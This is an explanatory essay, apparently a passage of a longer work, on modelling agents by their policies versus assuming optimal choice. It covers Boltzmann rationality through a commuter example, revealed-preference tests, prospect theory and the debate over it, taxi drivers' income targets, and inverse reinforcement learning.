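# Modelling agents by their policies instead of assuming they act optimally

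## Policies, rewards and the assumption of optimality

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent that follows it may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Predicting an agent requires a model of its policy, and there are two common ways to get one. One is to assume that the agent pursues some goal well, perhaps with random slips, and to work out the policy from the goal. The other is to represent the policy directly, usually by fitting it to records of what the agent did, and to leave open whether the agent pursues any goal.

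The more familiar approach is to assume that an agent pursues its goal well. This assumption is the core of rational choice theory, which underlies much of modern economics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it into machine learning, where programs that infer people's preferences from their behaviour generally treat that behaviour as an approximate attempt to maximise a numerical score.

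### The basic terms

A woman drives to work every weekday and can take route A in 12 minutes, route B in 10 or route C in 15. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses a similar commuter to show where the usual models of human behaviour go wrong.

The *state* is the description of the situation on which her modelled choice depends. The simplest version has only one state, "weekday morning, about to leave home". A richer version might add the weather or the day of the week. The *actions* are the three routes. Her policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s. If π(A|weekday morning) is 0.9, she takes route A on average nine weekday mornings out of ten.

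A *reward function* gives a numerical score to each action in each state, which the modeller takes to express what the agent wants. If the commuter cares only about time, a natural choice is minus the number of minutes, which gives −12 for A, −10 for B and −15 for C. These numbers need not correspond to anything in her head.

Many decisions play out over several steps, and for these the *return* matters, which is the sum of rewards from now on. If each minute on the road is scored as −1, the return of route B is −10. Modellers usually also *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so an agent rewarded only for arriving still has a reason to arrive sooner. With γ = 0, the agent considers only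 the next reward. The commuter makes one choice each morning, so the return of a route is minus its travel time in minutes, and we can ignore discounting.

The last term, the *decision rule* or planner, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any limits and biases it has. Reward and decision rule are separate assumptions. Two drivers who both want to save time may still behave differently because one compares the routes carefully and the other does not.

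### Three models of one commuter

The strictest decision rule is optimal choice, in which the agent follows the policy with the highest expected return. Under this rule, the commuter takes route B every morning with probability 1. The model is simple, but a single morning on route A refutes it, because the model gives that choice probability zero.

*Boltzmann rationality* softens the rule. The agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a number called beta:

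π(a|s) = exp(β × value of a) / sum of exp(β × value of b) over all options b

With beta at 0.5 and value equal to minus minutes, the weights are exp(−6) for A, exp(−5) for B and exp(−7.5) for C. Dividing them by B's weight gives 0.37, 1 and 0.08, which add up to 1.45. The probabilities are therefore 25% for A, 69% for B and 6% for C. Each extra minute multiplies a route's weight by about 0.61.

| Route | Minutes | Optimal choice | Boltzmann, β = 0 | Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | Boltzmann, β = 2 |
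|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0% | 33% | 25% | 2% |
| B | 10 | 100% | 33% | 69% | 98% |
| C | 15 | 0% | 33% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Beta is often called the rationality parameter, since zero gives random choice and large values approach optimal choice. Its value is meaningful only relative to the unit of reward. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that one can infer only the product of beta and the scale of the reward from choices. If the commuter's trips are measured in seconds instead of minutes and beta stays at 0.5, the model predicts route B with near certainty. Dividing beta by 60 restores the original percentages.

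Transport researchers use the same formula and call it the multinomial logit. Zheng, Takayasu and Takayasu (2026), in *Do Railway Commuters Exhibit Consistent Route Choice "Rationality" Across Different Contexts*, fitted it to phone location data from rail commuters in Tokyo and got a beta of 1.658 on a standardised cost scale. With that beta, commuters take the lower-cost of two routes about 84% of the time when the costs differ by one unit. For the woman with the three routes, a gap of 3.3 minutes between two routes would give the same 84%, although her beta is less than a third as large. Zheng and colleagues say they use "rationality" only as a metaphor for how strongly a population concentrates on the lower-cost routes.

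One argument for using an exponential goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what other options are available. Pitis uses a version in which the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options. The odds of A against B, times the odds of B against C, must equal the odds of A against C, so the function that turns value differences into odds must turn sums into products. If better options are also to get higher probability, that function must be an increasing exponential. This argument needs at least three options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a different argument: if we know only how far a person falls short of the best option on average, the most random distribution consistent with that fact is the Boltzmann distribution. With beta at 0.5, the commuter loses about 0.8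 minutes a day on average compared with always taking B, and assuming only that average loss gives the same probabilities of 25, 69 and 6%.

A well-known weakness of Luce's condition is that listing near-identical versions of an option separately raises their combined probability. If route A splits around a small park, taking 12 minutes either way, and the modeller lists the two branches as separate options, the probability of taking A by either branch rises from 25 to 40%, and B drops to 55%, though neither the commuter nor the roads have changed. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses this duplicates problem for robots that predict human movement, where the options are whole paths through space and many are nearly identical. So even when a model has an explicit goal, its predictions depend on how the modeller divides up the options.

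The remaining approach is to represent the policy directly. With few states and actions, the policy can be a table with a row for each state and a probability for each route, which the modeller fills in by counting. If a log of 20 ordinary mornings shows A 17 times and B 3 times, the row for ordinary mornings is 85%, 15% and 0%. With many states a table becomes unwieldy, so the modeller instead fits a function, such as a neural network, that takes a description of the state and returns the probabilities. Travel time may well be an input, but the method does not require a shorter time to make a route more likely. If the commuter prefers slow roads, the fitted policy will reflect that.

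### Four mornings on route A

Now suppose the commuter takes route A four days in a row. Under the Boltzmann model, this has a probability of 0.25 to the fourth power, or about 0.4%. Any particular sequence of four choices is fairly improbable (even four days of B has a probability of only 23%), but 0.4% is low enough to justify looking for another explanation. The run can be interpreted in at least three ways.

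She may value something about A. Perhaps it passes a bakery, or has fewer traffic lights. In that case the model had her decision rule right but her reward function wrong, so the modeller changes the reward. If A carries a bonus worth 6.5 minutes to her, the same Boltzmann rule with the same beta gives A a probability of about 90%, and her four days of taking A are no longer surprising. Real drivers often take slower routes too. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) used GPS devices to track cars in Minneapolis–St. Paul and found that only 13.5% of commute trips exactly followed the fastest route, though in almost 90% of all trips the chosen route took less than five minutes longer than the fastest. The possible reasons they list include dropping off a child, stopping briefly for coffee and liking some other feature of the road, but the GPS data don't show which reasons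 applied.

She may also simply have made a mistake four times. In that case, the modeller had the right reward and decision rule, and something unlikely happened. The modeller changes nothing, and the forecast for the fifth morning is still 25% for A and 69% for B. It would be the same after forty mornings on route A because, as Laidlaw and Dragan show, once the reward is known and fixed, Boltzmann rationality makes each action independent of all earlier actions, given the current state.

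The commuter may instead take route A out of habit, having once learned to drive to work that way and not reconsidered since. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020) reports an "inertial choice rate", the proportion of participants who stay on their habitual route although it is slower. On this reading, the commuter would gain by switching to B, but her reasons for taking A will persist. The modeller therefore leaves the reward unchanged and changes the policy, say to a 95% chance of taking A each day, which gives four days of A a probability of 81%. Whether the cause is habit, a mistaken belief about the travel times or ignorance that route B exists makes little difference to the forecast. In each case the error is a *systematic deviation*, a departure from optimal choice that recurs in the same direction. One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' central criticisms of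 models that add only random noise to rational choice is that they leave no room for such deviations.

All three readings fit the four mornings, but they predict different choices if roadworks add ten minutes to route A. If she likes the bakery as much as the 6.5-minute bonus implies, the model gives her only about a 6% chance of taking A, since the bakery is not worth a 12-minute detour. If her earlier trips were random errors, the chance is 0.2%. If she drives by habit, she may well keep taking A, at least for the first few days. Observations of this kind can help a modeller choose among readings that are already plausible, but a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) shows that behaviour alone cannot, in general, determine which reading is correct.

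### What each kind of model is for

Models of human behaviour have to meet different requirements for each of the three uses that Laidlaw and Dragan name: predicting what people will do, collaborating with them, and understanding their preferences.

Predicting what people will do requires only the probabilities of their actions. A traffic planner can estimate how many cars will be on route A at eight o'clock without knowing whether the drivers are hungry, careless or set in their ways. Collaborating with a person requires more information, because the partner's actions change the situations that the person faces. A navigation assistant that suggests route B has to predict how the commuter will respond to suggestions, but her record covers only mornings when she received none.

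A directly represented policy contains no reward function, so the modeller cannot use it alone to infer what the commuter wants, such as whether she would be glad to hear about route B. The modeller must add a decision rule, an assumption about how her wants lead to her actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, starts from such an assumption. The optimal policy is still useful here, even if nobody follows it, as the standard for judging that the commuter loses two minutes a day.

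Laidlaw and Dragan describe the trade-off between the two approaches roughly as follows. A model with an assumed goal needs little data and carries over to new situations, but it misses stable errors. If the commuter moves house and faces routes D, E and F, the modeller can use the travel times to forecast her choice before she has driven any of them. A direct policy captures stable errors, since it copies whatever she does, but it needs many observations and may be unable to predict anything about routes it has no record of. With only four mornings of data, counting trips gives A a probability of 100% and B a probability of 0%, which nobody should believe. A common repair is to add one imaginary trip on each route before counting, which gives A 71% and the other two 14% each, but almost half of the counted trips are then imaginary.

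This trade-off is a claim about how the models perform, and it needs testing. It would be wrong if people's errors were so large that the assumed goal gave poor forecasts even in new situations, where it is supposed to do best, or if a policy fitted to one setting carried over well to others. The two approaches also differ less sharply than the trade-off suggests. Laidlaw and Dragan note that a sufficiently flexible reward function amounts to imitation. If the modeller can attach any bonus to any route in any weather, the reward can reproduce every quirk in the data, but the model loses the advantage of needing little data.

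### What a policy model still assumes

Modelling a policy without assuming rationality drops the requirement that the probabilities follow from a goal, but keeps other assumptions. The agent may still be rational, since a table can represent "always take B" as easily as "always take A".

One difficulty is the choice of state. Suppose the commuter takes her son to nursery on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, always by route A, and drives by route B on the other two days. Her behaviour is perfectly regular, but a model whose only state is "weekday morning" will give A 60% and B 40% every day, and the modeller may mistake the effect of a missing variable, the day of the week, for noise. Murphy describes a related difficulty, perceptual aliasing, for robots that navigate by camera. An image of a door may correspond to many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action.

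The other assumption is some regularity across states. No two mornings are exactly alike, so a model that treated each as a new state could learn nothing from earlier ones. Using a table means assuming that all mornings in the same row are interchangeable. With a fitted function, the assumption is that similar states lead to similar actions, and the function's form and inputs determine what counts as similar. For people, this has some support in psychology, and Laidlaw and Dragan rely on it when they argue that a person who goes around an obstacle one way will tend to do so again. It can still fail, for instance on the first morning of the roadworks.

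The modeller can always relax the first assumption by adding to the state, if necessary until it includes the whole history. A policy whose state includes yesterday's route can represent a habit that builds up or wears off. The model then relies more heavily on the second assumption. If the state includes her route on each of the last five mornings, there are 243 possible histories, and a year of commuting provides roughly one morning of data for each.

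## Checking whether people choose optimally

A modeller can test the assumption that people choose optimally before relying on it, but usually doesn't know what those people want. A commuter who takes route A every morning although route B is faster may simply like route A. Economists therefore look for patterns of choice that no goal, or no goal of a specified kind, could produce. Failing such a test is much stronger evidence against the assumption than passing is for it, since people can also be consistent out of habit.

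### Inconsistent purchases

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Tuesday's basket would have cost only $8 on Monday, so she could have bought it and had $2 left for more fruit. If she has a fixed ranking of baskets and prefers more fruit to less, she must rank Monday's basket higher. But Monday's basket would also have cost $8 on Tuesday, which implies the opposite ranking.

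Economists call the general condition the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A person directly reveals a preference for basket x over basket y if she buys x when she could have afforded y. A chain of such purchases, x over y and y over z, reveals a preference for x over z. GARP allows her any tastes, but it requires that if she has revealed a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, then x must have cost at least as much as y when she bought y. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that whenever a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, the purchases maximise some utility function (a numerical score for each basket).

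GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and a single mistake can be enough to make a record fail. Afriat's index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious the violations are. It multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 before the comparisons, so that a $10 purchase reveals a preference only over baskets costing $10 × e or less. The index is the largest e that leaves no contradiction. For the shopper it is 0.8. At any higher value, her choices still imply that she strictly prefers each basket to the other. At 0.8, the alternative costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so she may be indifferent between the two.

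Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test online with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would count and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The computer drew a new budget line every round, which set how many points in one account the participant had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, it picked one round at random, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in the account that counted.

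The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954 on a stricter test with 50 rounds. Within the Dutch sample, the low-income group scored 3.3 percentage points below the high-income group, and the old scored 5.1 points below the young. Households in which the person managing the finances scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more wealth, after controls for income, education and other characteristics. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't show that consistent choices made anyone richer.

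The average score of 0.881 may overstate how close people came to choosing optimally, because GARP is a lenient standard. A participant who always puts everything into the first account scores a perfect 1, even if in some rounds that account is more expensive and the second offers more points at the same odds. To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's record with the two accounts swapped, then recomputed the index. The average fell to 0.733. Only 29 people had almost always put everything into the same account, so the fall must come largely from milder versions of the error.

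A high index is weak evidence of maximisation. Someone who splits the points equally whatever the prices also scores 1, and Choi and colleagues note that people may adopt such simple rules because the problem is too complex for them. The commuter who drives route A by habit would also pass. Low scores have several possible causes, including mouse slips, rules of thumb and a goal that changes between rounds.

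### Choices between gambles

GARP does not specify how a person values uncertain outcomes. Most models of an optimal agent also assume *expected utility*, which means that the agent values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that test this assumption.

| | Option A | Option B |
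|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% chance of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

Many people choose A in the first case and B in the second. Write u(1) and u(5) for the utility of one and five million, and set the utility of nothing to zero, which we can do because adding a constant to every utility changes no ranking. Choosing A in the first case then requires

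u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), or 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5)

and choosing B in the second requires

0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1)

These contradict each other whatever the two utilities are, so no one who maximizes expected utility would make both choices, however cautious or greedy they are.

Adding Boltzmann noise to the model doesn't explain the Allais pattern. In both cases the expected utility of A minus that of B is 0.11 u(1) − 0.10 u(5), and Boltzmann probabilities for two options depend only on this difference and on beta. If 80% of people take A in the first case, the model predicts that 80% take it in the second. Random error can make one person's answers inconsistent, but it can't produce a majority for A in one case and for B in the other, so the pattern is a systematic deviation from expected utility.

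The *common ratio effect* has a similar structure. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, and that can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces both parts of the expected utility formula. A value function v scores gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and a weighting function w replaces the probabilities. In their 1992 version, with the parameters they estimated, the functions are

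v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.61 for gains and g = 0.69 for losses

For a 10% chance of winning $25, the weight w(0.10) is 0.186, almost twice the true probability, and v(25) is 17.0. The gamble is worth 0.186 × 17.0 = 3.17 on the value scale, the same as a certain $3.70. Its expected value is only $2.50, so a person who follows these formulas will overpay for it. At 90% the weight is 0.71, and the person undervalues the gamble. With losses the pattern reverses, so the person avoids the gamble at 10% and takes it at 90% when the alternative is a certain loss equal to its expected value.

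| Gamble | Expected value | Equivalent certain amount | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeks risk |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $16.99 | Avoids risk |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.34 | Avoids risk |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.71 | Seeks risk |

This *fourfold pattern* is the most distinctive prediction of prospect theory. The factor of 2.25 cancels out when all outcomes are losses, but in mixed gambles it produces *loss aversion*, so a loss of $10 weighs about as much as a gain of $25.

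The same parameters reproduce the common ratio effect. An 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.61, so the certain $3,000 has the higher value. Chances of 20% and 25% get similar weights, 0.26 and 0.29, so the option with the larger prize has the higher value. The parameters don't reproduce the Allais choices with prizes in the millions. The formulas give B the higher value both times, because a value function fitted to much smaller sums makes $5 million worth about four times as much as $1 million. The theory can fit the Allais choices with a more sharply curved value function, but a modeller can't assume the 1992 parameters hold at all stakes.

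The results of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article have replicated well. The article used 20 choices between two options, arranged in 13 contrasts. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues gave these choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries for *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020). The results held for 94% of the items, some in weaker form, and for 12 of the 13 contrasts.

### Choices over time

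Expected return with discounting can fail in a similar way. Suppose a person values a reward r after a delay D at r/(1 + D), and chooses between 10 after one period and 15 after three. The smaller reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the larger 15/4 = 3.75, so the person takes the smaller one. If both delays are five periods longer, the smaller reward is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, and the larger 15/9, or about 1.67, so the person prefers to wait for the larger.

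Discounting by powers of γ, known as exponential discounting, can't produce this *preference reversal*. The first comparison is between 10γ and 15γ³, and the second is between 10γ⁶ and 15γ⁸. Dividing the first pair by γ and the second by γ⁶ reduces both comparisons to 10 against 15γ². An exponential discounter therefore takes the smaller reward in both cases if γ is below about 0.82, and waits for the larger one in both if γ is above that.

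The rule r/(1 + D) is the simplest form of *hyperbolic discounting*. A person who follows it also changes their mind as the rewards get closer. When both rewards are far enough away, they prefer the reward of 15 and plan to wait for it. They are indifferent when the smaller reward is three periods away (10/4 and 15/6 are both 2.5), and they prefer the smaller reward once it is closer than that. A model of such a person must specify whether they foresee this change of mind, which matters for agents that plan several steps ahead.

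### Taxi drivers and income targets

Experiments of this kind involve artificial choices and usually small stakes, so economists have also looked for deviations from optimal choice in people's ordinary work. Taxi drivers are convenient to study because many choose when to end a shift. Suppose a driver earns $30 an hour one day and $20 an hour another day. If he stops each day when he reaches $240, he works 8 hours on the good day and 12 on the bad one and makes $480 in total. If he works 12 hours on the good day and 8 on the bad one, he makes $520 for the same 20 hours. If hours are about equally tiring on both days, an optimal driver works longer when pay is high.

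As Farber (2014) recounts in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler reported in 1997 that New York drivers do the opposite, working fewer hours on days when their hourly wage is higher. They concluded that this behaviour was consistent with an income target. In prospect theory's terms, the target is the reference point, and falling short of it feels like a loss.

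Henry Farber has disputed this for years. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (Farber, 2008), he fitted a model in which each driver may have a reference level of income for the day. He found that drivers may have such a level, but that it varied substantially from day to day for the same driver, and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Such a target can't explain much about when drivers stop. In the 2014 paper, Farber used every trip in every New York cab from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when earnings opportunities rose, whether or not they could have anticipated the rise, as the standard model of labour supply predicts.

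Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that drivers work less after earning more during a shift, but that recent earnings have a strong effect and earlier earnings a progressively weaker one. Under a fixed daily target this timing wouldn't matter, since $50 counts the same whether it came in the morning or in the last hour. Thakral and Tô therefore estimate a model in which the reference point adjusts, with a lag, to earnings that differ from what the driver expected. A driver who had a good morning has come to expect more and keeps working, while one who had a good last hour hasn't adjusted yet and is more likely to go home. They argue that this reconciles the two sides. Evidence from Singapore also supports some form of targeting. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* treats bookings that fell through as accidental losses of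 income, and finds that drivers' responses fit an income-targeting model.

Together, these studies are strong evidence against a fixed daily target, but the effect of recent earnings still looks like a real deviation. Someone who models the driver's policy directly therefore needs to include in the state when the income was earned. A model that includes only hours worked and total income so far will fail to capture the deviation, however much data it has.

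The explanation matters more when conditions change. If the city raises fares by 10%, a driver with a fixed target of $240 who used to earn $20 an hour goes home after 10.9 hours instead of 12. A driver whose reference point adapts may shorten his shifts at first, but should stop doing so once he expects the higher fares.

### Taste or complexity

Prospect theory describes a pattern of choices, and economists disagree about what causes it. People may really dislike losses and value long shots, or they may find gambles hard to evaluate and fall back on rough guesses that err in predictable directions.

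Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk and keeping the difficulty. Participants saw 100 boxes containing amounts of money, for example 10 boxes with $25 and 90 with nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opens one box at random and pays its contents. In the "mirror" version, it opens all the boxes and pays the total divided by 100, which in this example is always $2.50. For each set of boxes, participants went down a list of guaranteed amounts that rose in steps of $1 and marked the point at which they would rather take the money. Since a mirror involves no risk, valuing it at anything other than its exact payoff is a mistake, whatever the person's taste for risk.

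The participants nevertheless showed the fourfold pattern in both versions. By Oprea's measure, it was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in mirrors also deviated more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 for deviations in the direction of prospect theory. A pure preference about risk would produce the pattern only in lotteries, and just 14% of participants showed this. Easier arithmetic made little difference. When the participants were students and the stakes were five times as high, the fourfold pattern weakened in both versions, and loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory consists of mistakes caused by complexity. He cites his work with Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, which applies the same method to delays and reaches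 a similar conclusion about hyperbolic discounting.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argue that participants valued lotteries and mirrors similarly because the experiment confused them. According to the abstracts in Wu's *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (2025), the similarity came largely from the 75% of participants who made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors at their exact payoff and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier published experiments, the rate was about 3%.

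Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a random amount between $0 and $25 will name $12.50 on average, which is far too much for the 10% gamble and far too little for the 90% one. Someone who is careless with lotteries will probably be careless with mirrors too, which produces a correlation between the answers to the two.

Oprea's *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025) argues that the comprehension questions were meant to teach. Participants had to correct each error before moving on, and in the mirror version the error rate fell by more than half over the questions. Only 12% of all errors were both in the last question and of a kind that suggests confusion between the two payment rules. The reply also argues that the result for error-free participants depends on using medians. Their mean valuations of mirrors still deviate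 significantly in the direction of prospect theory in every task, and about three quarters of all deviations go that way.

The first point is a good reason not to treat three quarters of the sample as confused. The second is less convincing. If four people in five value the 10% mirror correctly at $2.50 and the fifth answers at random between $0 and $25, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $4.50. A shifted mean could therefore come from a bias that most people share or from carelessness in a minority. The direction of the deviations doesn't tell us which, because nine in ten random answers are above $2.50.

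Oprea and Simonsohn disagree partly about what to call such answers. Oprea regards low-effort guesses as a typical response to complexity, while Simonsohn calls them measurement error. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies rejecting prospect theory, which he regards as a description whose meaning has long been unclear. It remains unclear how much of this guessing there was in the experiments that established the pattern. Many of those experiments, including the ones Ruggeri and colleagues repeated, asked people to choose between two options, where random answers pull the result towards 50:50 and can't produce a majority in the predicted direction. The evidence on two-option choices between mirrors conflicts. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors almost exactly like lotteries, while Simonsohn cites an experiment by Wu that found large differences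 between the two.

The largest study so far is *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. It compares risky and riskless versions of tasks that produce the common ratio effect and aversion to small risks. Bernheim and colleagues either stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk or asked subjects about each task and kept only the tasks they had understood. Either way, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks and became much weaker in the riskless ones. This is good evidence that, for these two patterns, much of the resemblance between risky and riskless choices comes from subjects confusing the two kinds of task. The experiment didn't focus on the fourfold pattern.

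The remaining behaviour is not necessarily a taste. Bernheim and colleagues found that checking whether people understood the facts of a task misses a substantial share of the choices they could have improved, even in riskless tasks where the right answer is known. Asking people how confident they are doesn't work well either. Subjects often reported low confidence because they were unsure that the gamble would pay off, which doesn't mean they chose badly. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* describes a comprehension check meant to stop subjects from misreading the confidence question in this way.

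### What depends on the answer

The person who pays $3.34 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $25 may dislike the prospect of a loss that much. If so, her dislike belongs in her reward function, and the insurance is worth its price to her. If she has instead misjudged the gamble and cares only about money, the error belongs in her decision rule, and she overpays by 84 cents on average. A model can predict the purchase equally well in both cases, but an adviser who talks her out of it harms her in the first case and helps her in the second.

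The forecasts also differ when conditions change, because a mistake should become rarer as people gain experience but a taste need not. Oprea cites several studies in which probability weighting, aversion to small risks and the Allais pattern weaken or disappear with experience. This favours the view that they are mistakes. Whichever view is right, a direct policy model fitted to beginners would not predict the change unless its state included experience.

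A model can also contain both parts. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) values a gamble P as

V(P) = Σ P(x)u(x) − c(P)

where u is the utility of each prize x and c, under certain conditions, is a cost of complexity. To see what such a cost can do, suppose that it depends only on the number of possible outcomes. In the second Allais choice both options have two outcomes, so the costs cancel. In the first, option B has three outcomes and the certain million has one, so the cost counts against B. A person whose u slightly favours B in both cases may then choose A in the first and B in the second, with no weighting of probabilities at all. In the paper's notion of complexity, gambles over the same set of prizes are equally complex, so comparing such gambles isolates the part that comes from u.

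Bernheim and colleagues argue that calling a choice a mistake requires a high standard of proof when the label is used to justify overriding people's choices. They also distinguish mistakes from choices that are *improvable*. A shortcut may be sensible for someone with limited time and attention, even though a helper with more of both could choose better on that person's behalf. The taxi driver with a fixed target earns $40 less over two days than he would by working the same number of hours at better times. If he values the satisfaction of reaching $240 every day, that satisfaction may make up for some or all of the lost $40. If he uses the target only because he finds it hard to judge whether a day is good, an app that tells him when to keep driving could be worth up to $40 to him.

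## Inferring a reward by assuming a decision rule

A modeller can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer what a taxi driver wants from a log of his shifts. The modeller assumes a decision rule and looks for a reward function that would have led to the logged behaviour under that rule, so any error in the rule carries over into the inferred reward.

### Optimal choice and the zero reward

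Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent acts optimally and asked which reward functions fit that assumption. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the observed policy. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads on average to a better next state. For every state s and every action a,

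Σ P(s′|s, observed action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over the possible next states s′. V is a discounted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a computer can find solutions quickly.

Far too many rewards satisfy the inequality. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is zero everywhere, and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 whatever the agent did. Under that reward, every action is equally good.

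For a commuter who always takes route A, the conditions reduce to R_A ≥ R_B and R_A ≥ R_C, where R_A is the total reward of route A. Setting all three rewards to zero satisfies them, and so does any liking for A strong enough to outweigh its two extra minutes. If she takes A on eight mornings and B on two, both routes must be optimal, so R_A must equal R_B. The modeller learns nothing from the eight-to-two ratio, since an optimal agent may divide its choices between equally good options in any way.

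Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed actions are better than the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. For the commuter who always takes A, if the penalty is small, this method gives A the highest reward the modeller allows and the other routes the lowest. The limits the modeller chose then determine how strongly she seems to prefer A.

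### Adding noise and a prior

If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we can learn about the routes' rewards from how she split her mornings between them. We leave out route C, which she never took. The odds of A against B are exp(β(R_A − R_B)). Her ten mornings are most probable when these odds are 8:2, so β(R_A − R_B) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

As Pitis pointed out, we can infer only this product from choices. If the modeller sets beta at 0.5, the difference is 2.8 minutes in favour of A, and since A takes two minutes longer, something about it must be worth 4.8 minutes to her. With beta at 0.1 the difference is 13.9 minutes, and with beta at 2 it is 0.7. Ten mornings are also too few to establish that she prefers A, since at a beta of 0.5 the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 5.9 minutes.

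Ramachandran and Amir proposed Bayesian IRL in 2007 as a way to handle this kind of uncertainty. The modeller starts with a prior probability P(R) for each candidate reward and updates it with the record:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × product over the record of π_R(a|s)

Here π_R is the Boltzmann policy for reward R, in which the value of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which shows how uncertain the reward remains given the recorded behaviour.

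Suppose the modeller assigns 95% probability to the theory that the commuter cares only about time and 5% to the theory that a bakery makes A worth six extra minutes. With beta at 0.5, her ten mornings are about 350 times more probable under the bakery theory, so its probability rises from 5% to 95%. If she actually drives A by habit, the modeller still ends up assigning 95% to the bakery theory, because the modeller never considered habit.

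Variation in the travel times would help to separate beta from the reward. Suppose roadworks add four minutes to A, and over the next ten mornings she takes A four times and B six times. The log odds of her taking A have fallen from 1.39 to −0.41, which is 0.45 for each added minute. If the modeller gives each minute of travel a reward of −1, beta is 0.45, and A has a bonus worth about five minutes.

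This works only if the driver follows the Boltzmann rule. A driver with a strong habit would hardly respond to the roadworks and might still take A seven times out of ten. The same calculation then gives a beta of 0.13 and a bonus of about 12 minutes, and a stronger habit would make the inferred preference for A even larger.

### From single choices to whole routes

A route on a real road network consists of hundreds of choices, and a driver's record covers only a tiny fraction of the possible routes. Modellers therefore often describe each route by a list of features f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum θ·f. They then have to learn only the weights θ.

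One way to find the reward weights is to match feature counts. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Brian Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of this driver should produce the same totals for the same trips. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, equal totals mean equal reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert, measured by the expert's reward, without recovering that reward.

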